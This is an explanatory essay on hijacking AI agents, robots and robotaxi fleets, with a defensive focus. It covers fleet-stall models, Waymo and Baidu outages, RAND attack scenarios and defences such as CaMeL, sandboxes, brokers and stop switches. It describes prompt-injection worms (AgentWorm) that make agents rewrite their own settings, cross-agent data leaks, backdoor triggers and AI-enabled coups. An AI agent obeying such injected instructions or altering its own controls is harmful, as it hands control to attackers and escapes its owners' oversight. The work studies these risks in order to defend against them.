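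Developers could try to give AI systems some capacity to refuse orders. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, rejects "blind obedience" and treats anyone who has stolen a model's weights as having no legitimate authority over it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes the constitution's comparison of Claude with a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". The constitution also says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request.

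This describes what Anthropic wants and isn't evidence that Claude would behave this way in a coup. Refusing orders also wouldn't stop someone who retrains a stolen model or commands a robot's motors directly. But a model that refuses some orders would make a takeover harder for anyone who can only talk to it.

Some readers questioned efforts to prevent AI-enabled coups. One pointed out that a leader could use the threat as an excuse to put allies in charge of AI companies. Another argued that if a takeover by people is much less bad than one by AI systems pursuing their own goals, and makes the second less likely, then preventing coups could do more harm than good. One reply was that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with great power while most people opposed the plan, which would make it easier for misaligned systems to take over. Davidson and colleagues also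 note that many precautions help against both kinds of takeover, including audits for secret loyalties and better security around training. This overlap is the stronger answer for hijacking, because protecting a model from tampering doesn't require anyone to decide which kind of takeover is worse.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 response, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model makes some of these paths more plausible because targeted disruption would require fewer people to cooperate. This is a narrower claim than saying a small group could now govern a country. Hijacking would also help most with disruption, since a plotter might only need to disable the loyal part of the army for one night.

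### How much of this is new?

Engineers who protect factories and power stations can fairly say they have dealt with hijacking for decades. Vitek Boden turned sewage pumps against a town in 2000, and Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges without using a language model. In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which were meant to shut the plant down before an accident. Vermeer and colleagues accept much of this argument. They think existing best practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risk from robots in most settings, if companies applied them properly.

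Stolen data can also lead to violence, which makes the contrast with hijacking less sharp. In 2018, Citizen Lab reported that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident who was in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents murdered Khashoggi in Istanbul that October. Abdulaziz believes the surveillance contributed to the murder, though nobody has proved it. But the killers still had to travel to Istanbul, where Turkish investigators could identify them. A hijacked machine already near the victim could make that trip unnecessary.

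Theft can also lead directly to hijacking. Stealing a password breaches confidentiality, and the breach becomes a hijacking when someone logs in with the password and starts giving commands. At Binance, the attackers used stolen credentials to move the money.

A hijacked general-purpose machine can do many more kinds of harm than a single-purpose one. A hijacked sewage pump can spill sewage or stop pumping, and an engineer can list nearly everything that might go wrong. An attacker who found one way to take over a humanoid robot with working hands could make it start a fire, open a gas tap, lock a door or push someone down the stairs. This is why Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers with highly capable AI.

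Unlike the machines in earlier attacks, a hijacked AI agent can also work out for itself how to carry out an attack. Boden knew the pumps because he had supervised their installation, and Stuxnet's developers had to learn how the centrifuges at Natanz worked. An attacker who controls capable agents could give them all the same goal and let each find a way to achieve it in a building or network the attacker has never seen. Vermeer and colleagues describe future robots carrying out malicious instructions "with intelligent autonomy".

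Researchers have already demonstrated much of this in software, where the adaptive worm planned a separate attack for each computer on its test network. The evidence for robots is much weaker. Nagaraja and colleagues' hijacked kitchen robot had trouble with a four-step plan even in simulation. Newer robots may do considerably better, but an attacker today would probably gain more from hijacking a software agent than from hijacking a humanoid robot.

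Better robots will also be harder to make safe with the usual industrial methods. A factory can put a fence around a robot arm and limit its speed and force because the engineers know exactly which job the arm does. A household robot has to work among people and be strong enough to lift a heavy pan or help someone out of a chair, and anyone who hijacks it can use that strength.

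## How much harm could a hijacked fleet do?

Hijacked cars can do harm without hitting anyone. If enough of them stop in the road at once, they block the traffic behind them, and ambulances and fire engines can't get through. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (*Physical Review E*, 2019), Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated how many stalled cars it would take to do this in Manhattan. They assumed that a large number of internet-connected cars stop at the same time, and did not examine how an attacker would get in.

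### How many stalled cars it takes to cut up a city

Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes block a two-lane road if they are so close together that no other car can weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set this distance, *s*, at 14 metres from centre to centre, twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. Suppose that cars stall at random places on a road of length *L*, with *ρ* stalled cars per kilometre in each lane. The chance that at least one pair blocks the road is

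$$P = 1-\left[1-\frac{s}{L}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)\right]^{(\rho L)^2}.$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a given pair leaves a gap, and the exponent is the number of pairs. A kilometre of road with six stalled cars in each lane has 36 pairs, each with a 2.8% chance of blocking the road. The chance that at least one pair blocks the road is about 64%, although six cars per lane is less than 5% of what the road can hold.

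Physicists call this percolation, which here means that scattered obstacles happen to line up into a complete barrier. Such a barrier stops traffic at once, whereas an ordinary jam grows gradually behind a broken-down car. The formula closely matched simulated traffic and the recorded positions of real drivers.

The researchers then took a street map of Manhattan, blocked each street at random with the probability from the formula, and checked which junctions a driver could still reach. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the network broke into pieces of similar size, and no large connected part of the city remained. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply beyond that point.

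This threshold is a density, so the share of cars hackers would have to stop depends on how busy the roads are. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*, a summary from the researchers' university, puts it at 20% of all cars at rush hour. In moderate traffic it is about 30%. Stopping 10% at rush hour would be enough to keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

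These results describe the first minutes after an attack, when the cars have stopped where they were and nobody has moved them. Jams that built up later would make things worse, while police clearing a lane or an ambulance driving on the pavement would help.

### Could a robotaxi fleet do it?

The American robotaxi company Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It has 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), which averages about 345 cars in each. San Francisco had about 1,000 in December 2025 (Axios, 2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*). A thousand cars would make up 20% of traffic only if there were 5,000 cars on the road, and a large city has many times that number at rush hour. In the Manhattan model, even 2,500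 stalled cars left more than 95% of the street network intact. A robotaxi fleet of today's size is therefore far below the 20% threshold, although in one simulation those 2,500 cars blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

A flaw in ordinary connected cars could disrupt a whole city. Each of the four largest carmakers accounts for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that if hackers stopped all of one maker's cars at rush hour, the chance of citywide disruption would be above 40%, rising to above 95% with two makers. For comparison, New York City has at most about 30 traffic accidents at any one time.

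Robotaxis give an attacker a different advantage, because they can drive to a chosen place before they stop. In *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, Vivek (2020) modelled an attack on chosen junctions in Boston, using phone location records from the morning rush hour. Almost 80% of drivers' quickest routes passed through 5% of the junctions, and a tenth of the routes passed through a single junction. In the model, stopped cars filled half of the city's road space within two to four hours of an attack on key junctions.

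The Boston model makes the pessimistic assumptions that cars keep setting out at the rush-hour rate for hours and that drivers who find their route blocked join the queue instead of turning back. But its result still means that the Manhattan threshold is not a safe limit for a fleet that an attacker can steer, because a few dozen cars on the right bridges might do more harm than a thousand in random places.

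### What happened when real fleets stopped

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human assistant and wait for the answer. The company had about 70 such assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reports. From about 5 p.m. the assistants could not keep up with the requests, and cars sat waiting at junctions.

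Waymo (2026) told California's regulators that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so somebody had to fetch the car in at most 64 cases. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, which is nearly twice as many as were in the area and appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars.

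A few cars in the wrong places did most of the known harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that encountered a stalled Waymo while responding to a call and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a crew on the way to a fire, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, until the mayor contacted the company directly. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars on the afternoon and evening of the blackout, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes its records miss many others because staff were busy with the emergency, but it says it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

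Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This took time, and most of the incident reports date from between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

A smaller fleet in China stopped more completely. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports of robotaxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer who put the number at 100 or more. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site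 凤凰网, says that the emergency button and the phone in the car brought no effective help and that traffic police had to get people out. Other vehicles ran into the back of some stopped cars, but the police reported no injuries.

The same article attributes the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud service, which triggered a safety rule that stops a car where it is. This explanation is plausible, but Baidu had not published the cause when the service partly resumed in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities suspended new robotaxi permits for several months and began to allow them again in July.

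Neither city broke into disconnected pieces, which fits the Manhattan results. But both events were mild compared with a hijacking, because nobody chose the time or the places, and the cars stopped out of caution. Waymo also still controlled its cars, so most of them could drive away. A hijacker who locked the company out could have left crews with 829 cars to fetch instead of at most 64.

Waymo can now send instructions to all its cars at once during a regional power cut, so they no longer need to consult an assistant at each dark traffic light, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This should help in the next blackout, but a channel for directing a whole fleet at junctions would also be very valuable to a hijacker. The cars can still get stuck for other reasons. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco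 service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026) in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

### RAND's threat table and port scenario

No fleet has attacked anyone or even been stopped by an attack, so there are only scenarios for anything worse than blocked roads. Vermeer and colleagues sort the possibilities by who controls the robots and how much harm they do.

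| Who is in control | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking people and their families, extortion | Occasional assaults | One attack with mass casualties | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with mass casualties |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, staff and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency of people, AI and robots | General warfare |

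The table gives no probabilities. Its only empty cell is the one for individuals and catastrophe, so Vermeer and colleagues evidently think that even with very capable AI, the worst outcomes would require an organisation.

Their most detailed example is a hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks in the area. Other vehicles block the motorways to keep emergency services out, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work close enough to be at risk from blast, fire or chemicals. The United States loses a significant part of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum, and a third of its container shipping capacity is disrupted.

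This is a scenario, not a forecast. It assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and no such system existed when RAND published the paper in September 2025. Vermeer and colleagues note that experts disagreed about when it would arrive. A hijacker would also need a person or another robot to obtain explosives and load them into the delivery vehicles without attracting attention. Blocking the roads, another part of the scenario, would require much less, as San Francisco learned when it happened there unintentionally.

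### Who is to blame?

The harm also depends on how a government responds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. Retaliation might deter a government but not an AI agent that no government controls, and the United States might need China's help to shut such agents down. A wrong guess could start a conflict with a country that had nothing to do with the attack. Many participants also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely.

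Four role-playing sessions can't show how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do. But attribution is a real problem in hijackings, where the machines doing the harm belong to the victims, as the sewage pumps in Maroochy did.

### What a worm might cost

Halstead and Righetti (2026) try to estimate the danger in monetary terms, which the RAND papers do not do. Their report for the research organisation GovAI, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, covers worms that wipe or encrypt data on ordinary computers. It does not cover robots or count injuries.

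Their model breaks the risk into three parts: how many attackers could make such a worm, how many of those would be willing to release it, and how much damage it would do. They start from two 2017 worms, estimating that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and that NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine but spread worldwide, cost about $10 billion. They think either could have cost around $100 billion with modest changes to the code.

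NotPetya, like WannaCry, used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits" because they require no action from the victim, give the attacker extensive control and affect widely used software. They consider such exploits much harder to develop than any other part of a worm, so they mainly ask what would happen if AI made them easier to develop. In their scenario, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop one alone in three months, using an AI model that anyone can download and that has no safeguards.

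Under that assumption, the model adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. This figure is an average over many years, most of which would have no major worm. For example, raising the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm by ten percentage points adds $1 billion to the expected damage each year. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed security experts and forecasters with strong track records. The typical respondent thought the scenario would roughly triple the chance in 2026 of a worm that costs at least $10 billion, and would raise the expected damage from all such worms two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

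Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release a worm and how capable middling hackers are. Halstead and Righetti present the figures as rough orders of magnitude. Some answers are also out of date. The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. They answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model far better at writing exploits, and the report now calls both dates conservative. The focus on elite exploits might also make the estimate too low, since the adaptive worm needed only common flaws and weak passwords.

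### The case against cyber-doom

Predictions of digital catastrophe have a poor record. The security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, and the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor in 2012. The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no known cyberattack had been an act of war, which must be violent, a means to an end and politically motivated. The attacks that had happened were sabotage, espionage and subversion, and they often let governments use less force than before.

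In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), the communication scholar Sean Lawson criticised another assumption, that a society falls apart when its technology fails. Research on blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing suggests that people seldom panic and usually improvise and help each other. Before the Second World War, air-power theorists wrongly expected that bombing cities would quickly break a country's will. Later events have mostly supported Lawson. When hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers went to the substations and restored it within hours by working the switches by hand.

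This is a serious objection to the Boston model, in which drivers keep entering a growing jam for hours, whereas in San Francisco the city advised people to stay at home and Waymo withdrew its cars. It also weakens the port scenario, where a long series of attacks all succeed and the defenders hardly interfere. It applies less to GovAI's estimate, because that starts from the cost of two real worms, though a sceptic could fairly question the hypothetical $100 billion versions. It barely affects the Manhattan threshold, which describes only the first minutes, before anyone has had time to adapt. A city's recovery by the next day also doesn't help a patient whose ambulance was 40 minutes late.

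Rid's argument about violence may not hold in the future. He pointed out that computer code has no force of its own and can injure people only through a machine it controls. For most of the period he studied, attackers mainly reached office computers, which lack the force to injure anyone. A driverless lorry has that force, so the absence of deaths in the past is weaker evidence about a future with many such lorries.

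Lawson's argument depends on people being able to take over by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did. Taking over a robotaxi is harder. When a Waymo blocks a fire engine in San Francisco, firefighters first try hand signals and then speak to Waymo's staff through the car. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. If a hijacker controlled the car, the firefighters might have to wait for a tow truck.

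## Which defences work, and what does each leave open?

A city can tow away one hijacked robotaxi, but it would need hundreds of tow trucks to clear a hijacked fleet. The most valuable defences therefore keep one attack from succeeding everywhere at once. Matsuoka compares defences by working out what an attacker would need for the "Order 66" scenario, in which a fleet of AI agents deletes files en masse.

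### Six conditions and three routes

| Condition | What it means | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Implant | A malicious rule is in the agents' models, memory or add-ons | Checks on updates and add-ons |
| Survival | The rule lasts until someone needs it | A sandbox that discards changes |
| Trigger | Something activates the rule | Keeping outside text away from decisions |
| Authority | The agents have permission to delete files | A separate program that checks each action |
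| Target | Important files are within the agents' reach | Network separation, read-only storage |
| Failed recovery | The owner cannot contain the damage and restore the files | Protected backups |

All six have to hold at the same time. The attacker also needs a way to reach many agents, and Matsuoka identifies three. The attacker can plant the rule before release, in a popular model or add-on, or seed it afterwards, for instance in a memory that many agents share. In both cases someone then has to broadcast the trigger. Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to their peers, as a worm does, with no broadcast. If *C* stands for all six conditions together, the attack needs

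$$C \text{ and } \big[(\text{planted and broadcast}) \text{ or } (\text{seeded and broadcast}) \text{ or } (\text{spread by peers})\big].$$

Removing any one of the six conditions makes *C* false, so the attack fails by every route. Blocking one route leaves the others open. A company that inspects every add-on can keep out a planted rule, but an attacker can still write the rule into shared memory. If the company also protects the memory, infected agents can still pass the rule to one another. To stop the attack by blocking routes alone, the company has to block either the broadcast and peer spread, or planting, seeding and peer spread. Some infections between peers can still occur, as long as the reproduction number for the whole mixed fleet stays below one.

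The formula treats each condition as either present or absent, but real defences rarely work completely. A control that works on 95% of 10,000 agents still leaves 500 that can delete files. In Matsuoka's example of a well-protected fleet, at least two controls block each path.

Some conditions are also much harder to remove than others. To rule out an implant, a company has to know that no malicious rule is hidden anywhere in a model or its memory, and existing backdoor detectors can't guarantee that. Attackers who learn how a filter for malicious text works can reword their text until it passes. But ordinary software can decide whether an agent may delete a particular file, and it can do so the same way every time, without judging anyone's intentions. Matsuoka therefore prioritizes authority, targets and recovery.

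This advice also holds for attacks that need no implant or trigger. Someone who exploited the faulty permissions in Shark's cloud service could have sent commands directly to a vacuum, but the vacuum could have carried out only those it was authorised to. Recovery is less useful for machines that can injure people.

### Updates that one thief cannot forge

A digital signature shows that an update came from the software's maker, but not that the update is current. An attacker who intercepts a machine's downloads can offer a genuine old version with a known flaw, or keep sending the version the machine already has so that it never receives a repair. The Update Framework's *Security*, which explains a free design for update systems, describes these attacks and several others. Under this design, machines reject anything older than what they have already seen, and signatures expire unless the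 maker renews them. An important update needs signatures from several keys, so an attacker who steals only one can't forge it, and the maker can quickly replace a stolen key.

Uptane adapts this design for vehicles. The carmaker runs two servers, the image repository and the director. The image repository holds the approved software, which people sign with keys kept offline. The director automatically selects the software each car should install, so its keys have to stay online, where an intruder is more likely to steal them. A computer in the car that runs the full set of checks installs software only if both servers have approved it, so someone who breaks into only the director can't add malicious code.

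Some of the dozens of small computers in a car are too slow or have too little memory for these checks, so Uptane lets them check only the director's signature. An attacker who steals the director's key and can send messages on the car's internal network could install malware on these computers, which have no truly secure way to reject the stolen key later. Uptane's guidance recommends the full checks wherever possible.

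These designs mainly stop attackers from planting software, and they don't help if someone changes the code before the maker signs it. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) describes in-toto, an extension to Uptane that addresses part of this problem by verifying the supply chain behind an update.

Makers can also limit the damage by sending an update to a small part of the fleet first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update with an accidental fault to all its customers at once. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, although the company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases. But staging works only if the fault appears early. A logic bomb set to go off in three months would pass through every stage.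 Staging also delays urgent repairs, so the maker has to decide for each update which danger is greater.

### What stopped AgentWorm

In the AgentWorm experiments, Zhang and colleagues first tested written warnings of the kind that owners of OpenClaw agents share online. General advice to be careful lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside messages as data, not instructions, lowered it to 53%. The most specific warning, which forbade the agent to change its own settings at a stranger's request, lowered it to 37%. The agent reads the warning and the worm's instructions from the same file, so it often gives them equal weight and follows whichever is more concrete.

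They then tried two controls built into OpenClaw that don't depend on the model's judgement. One limits which commands an agent can run. The other, a sandbox, confines the agent's tools to a temporary copy of its environment and discards every change when the session ends.

| Control | Agent saved the worm | Agent ran the payload | Agent passed the worm on | Full attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
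| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero for command limits is misleading because, although the payloads could not run, the worm kept spreading almost as before. The agents could still edit their own settings through a separate tool. The worm would become harmful again if an owner relaxed the limits or an attacker wrote a payload that needed no forbidden command. The sandbox stopped the worm from surviving, because the worm's changes never reached the real settings file.

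None of the observed deployments used either control. The researchers examined settings files published on the code-sharing site GitHub, including 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of settings that people had used. Of the backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop AgentWorm, which arrives in a chat the agent has already joined. If the sandbox were in common use, at least a few of these 50 files should have had it on, although they are not a random sample of more than 40,000 installations and the most careful owners may not publish theirs.

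Convenience explains some of this. One owner relaxed the setting after complaining of spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands. Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, which seems right, since most people never change a default. A flaw in the sandbox could still let an attacker out, and a sandbox around an agent's files doesn't stop the agent from sending emails or moving money through an outside account whose password it holds.

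### Keeping outside text away from decisions

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025 to keep outside text from triggering harmful actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of a meeting and email a summary to a colleague. A language model called the planner sees only this request and writes a program that lists the steps. Ordinary software runs the program, and a second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary. The software never shows the notes or the summary to the planner. If the notes contain an instruction to delete files, no files are deleted, because the program has no step that does so.

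An attacker might still corrupt the information inside a legitimate plan, for instance by making the model that reads the notes return the wrong email address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that, to prevent this, CaMeL labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, then checks the labels against a set of rules before each action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with this protection in place.

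Agents that are safe alone may become unsafe when they work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents CaMeL's separation of planning from reading, without its optional rules about data. One agent read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinator never showed this instruction to its own planner, but its request to the messaging agent included a summary that contained it. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its plan.

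Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The difference between 0.2% and zero matters because an attacker would choose an attack that exploits the handover between agents, as the researchers did with the job applicants. The fix made the agents less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

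Planning in advance is harder when an agent has to look at a screen to know what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write out branches for everything it might meet, such as a cookie pop-up. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones. An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can choose among those already in it. When the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie pop-up, the agent clicked on it.

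A robot with a prepared plan would have the same weakness. If the plan includes a detour in case of a road-closed sign, anyone who puts up such a sign can send the robot on the detour. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so a trigger in the request, such as a client's name, could still activate a backdoor in the planner.

Simplified versions of these defences may not work at all. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style control on agents that type commands into a computer and found no clear drop in successful attacks. It also tested a version of Progent, which enforces limits on each tool from outside the model. That did no better, and it cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models for which usefulness was measured. Both defences were adapted for this test, so the results do not show that the original systems fail.

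### Limiting what a hijacked system can reach

Least privilege means giving each system only the access its job requires, so an agent that drafts letters wouldn't have permission to delete backups. Network separation keeps targets out of reach and makes it harder for infected machines to find others.

Matsuoka recommends that every action an agent proposes go through a broker, a separate program that checks the operation, the destination and the amount. Suppose the broker lets each agent delete up to 100 old files an hour. This stops a single hijacked agent from emptying the archive. But an attacker who controls 10,000 agents can delete a million files in an hour without any agent exceeding its limit. The broker also needs a limit for all agents combined.

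The broker protects only what passes through it. AgentWorm got around OpenClaw's command limits because the agents had another way to write files, and any forgotten connection or old password could also provide a way around the broker. Instructions alone do not enforce a boundary either. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests that reached real companies' systems, the model was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open.

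Separate networks also need some outside contact, even if only for updates and repairs. The Jeep's entertainment system and brakes were on different networks, but the researchers were able to put their own software on the chip that connected them. Natanz had no direct internet connection, but Stuxnet probably got in on a USB stick.

### A simple controller that can overrule the main one

Robots and vehicles can have a physical version of the broker. In a Simplex architecture, the main controller does the ordinary work while a monitor watches the machine's state. If the machine is about to become unsafe, the monitor hands control to a safety controller simple enough for engineers to test or prove correct. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes BlueBox, which puts this safety controller on separate hardware and vetoes commands that would flip a drone over or take it outside its permitted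 area.

The monitor has to act while the machine can still recover. Suppose a robot moves at speed *v*, can slow down at rate *a*, and has a monitor that takes a time *τ* to react. It needs a clear distance of

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A delivery robot travelling at 2 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared, with a reaction time of a tenth of a second, needs 1.2 metres to stop. With the same reaction time, a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 52 metres. For more complicated movements, engineers often can't calculate the exact limit and have to choose a cautious one, which makes the safety controller interrupt normal work more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a system intended to reduce these interruptions by choosing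 among several safety controllers. The system stayed safe in simulations and on real robots when the researchers deliberately introduced faults, but they didn't test it against attackers, who would look for whatever the monitor had missed.

The guarantee holds only while the monitor and the safety controller run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash in the operating system they share with the main controller could stop both. An attacker could also target them first, as Triton's developers did at a petrochemical plant. A safety controller should therefore have its own hardware and sensors, and should not accept updates through the main computer.

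Even a perfect safeguard of this kind prevents only the harms its designers described. It could stop a hijacked lorry from hitting an obstacle, but not from parking across the entrance to a fire station. It still seems well worth having for most robots near people, because the injuries that matter most come from speed and force, which are easy to measure.

### Software with a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can show that a program meets a written specification in every case, as long as the proof's assumptions hold, whereas testing covers only the cases someone tried. From 2012, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach on vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

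The engineers rebuilt the helicopter's most important components around seL4, a small operating system core that has been proved to keep programs separate from one another. They did not prove every program on board correct. In 2015 DARPA gave a team of professional hackers control of a less important part of the helicopter's computer system, and they could not get from there to the flight controls.

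Such proofs used to take too much work for most products. The original proof for seL4 covered about 8,700 lines of code and took 11 person-years, not counting the tools the team had to build first. A modern car has many millions of lines. AI has since greatly reduced the work, because models can now write the proofs and a small program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the model. Increasingly, the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Update systems are a good candidate because their rules are precise. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) describes proofs about Uptane's design and about parts of the software that runs it in the car.

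No one can write an exact specification for everything a self-driving car does, since no one can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete proofs for realistic systems of this kind as out of reach and recommends adding controls that work while the machine is running. A proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as described. If the specification says to obey anyone who has the owner's password, a correct program will obey a thief who has it.

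### Backups that the agents cannot touch

The NotPetya worm wiped almost all of the roughly 150 domain controllers at the shipping company Maersk, the servers that held its user accounts and the map of its network. The servers backed one another up, which would have worked if only a few had failed. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy.

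A company can deliberately keep the kind of offline copy that Maersk had by luck. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, with credentials that no ordinary agent has. The agents must also be unable to change how long the company keeps its backups, or a hijacker could set them all to expire. These measures remove failed recovery from the six conditions, but they don't prevent the first deletions or get stolen data back.

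Before cleaning any agent, the company should cancel the agents' passwords, cut their outside connections and turn off synchronisation. Otherwise an infected agent could put the malicious rule back into one that engineers have just cleaned. The company can take these steps before it has found the implant. It should then restore access gradually, after testing the rebuilt agents.

### The remote stop switch

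A remote stop switch can end a hijacking before anyone knows how the attacker got in. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and that the dealer had locked it remotely after it reached Chechnya.

But an attacker who gains control of the shutdown switch can also stop the fleet. In 2010, more than 100 customers of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop. The dealership had installed devices that could disable a car if its buyer fell behind on payments, and police said a former employee had got into the system with a colleague's login. Stopping a whole robotaxi fleet may be exactly what an attacker wants, as the stalled cars in San Francisco and Wuhan showed.

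One answer is to require several people to approve a stop. Suppose that each person's key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, and that each person has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If these events are independent, the chances are:

| Approvals needed | Thief can stop the fleet | Company cannot stop the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder | 2% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.01% |
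| Any two of three | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 14% |

With these invented numbers, requiring approval from any two of three keyholders is better than relying on one on both counts. The advantage shrinks if all three keep their keys on the same company network, where one intruder can take them all, or if the second approval takes several minutes while the machines are doing harm.

The switch also has to work when an attacker controls the main computer. Connecting the switch to the separate safety controller would help with flaws like the one that lets an attacker lock out a Vision 60's operator. The safety controller could also control how the machine stops, since a lawnmower can turn off its motor, but a drone has to land and a car should leave the road first.

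A robot vacuum cleaner or lawnmower harms nobody by standing still, so the case for a stop switch is strong. Someone who stole the switch for a fleet of driverless cars could stop thousands of them at once, so the maker should limit each command to one area or a few hundred cars, even though this would slow a genuine emergency stop.

### Mixing different software

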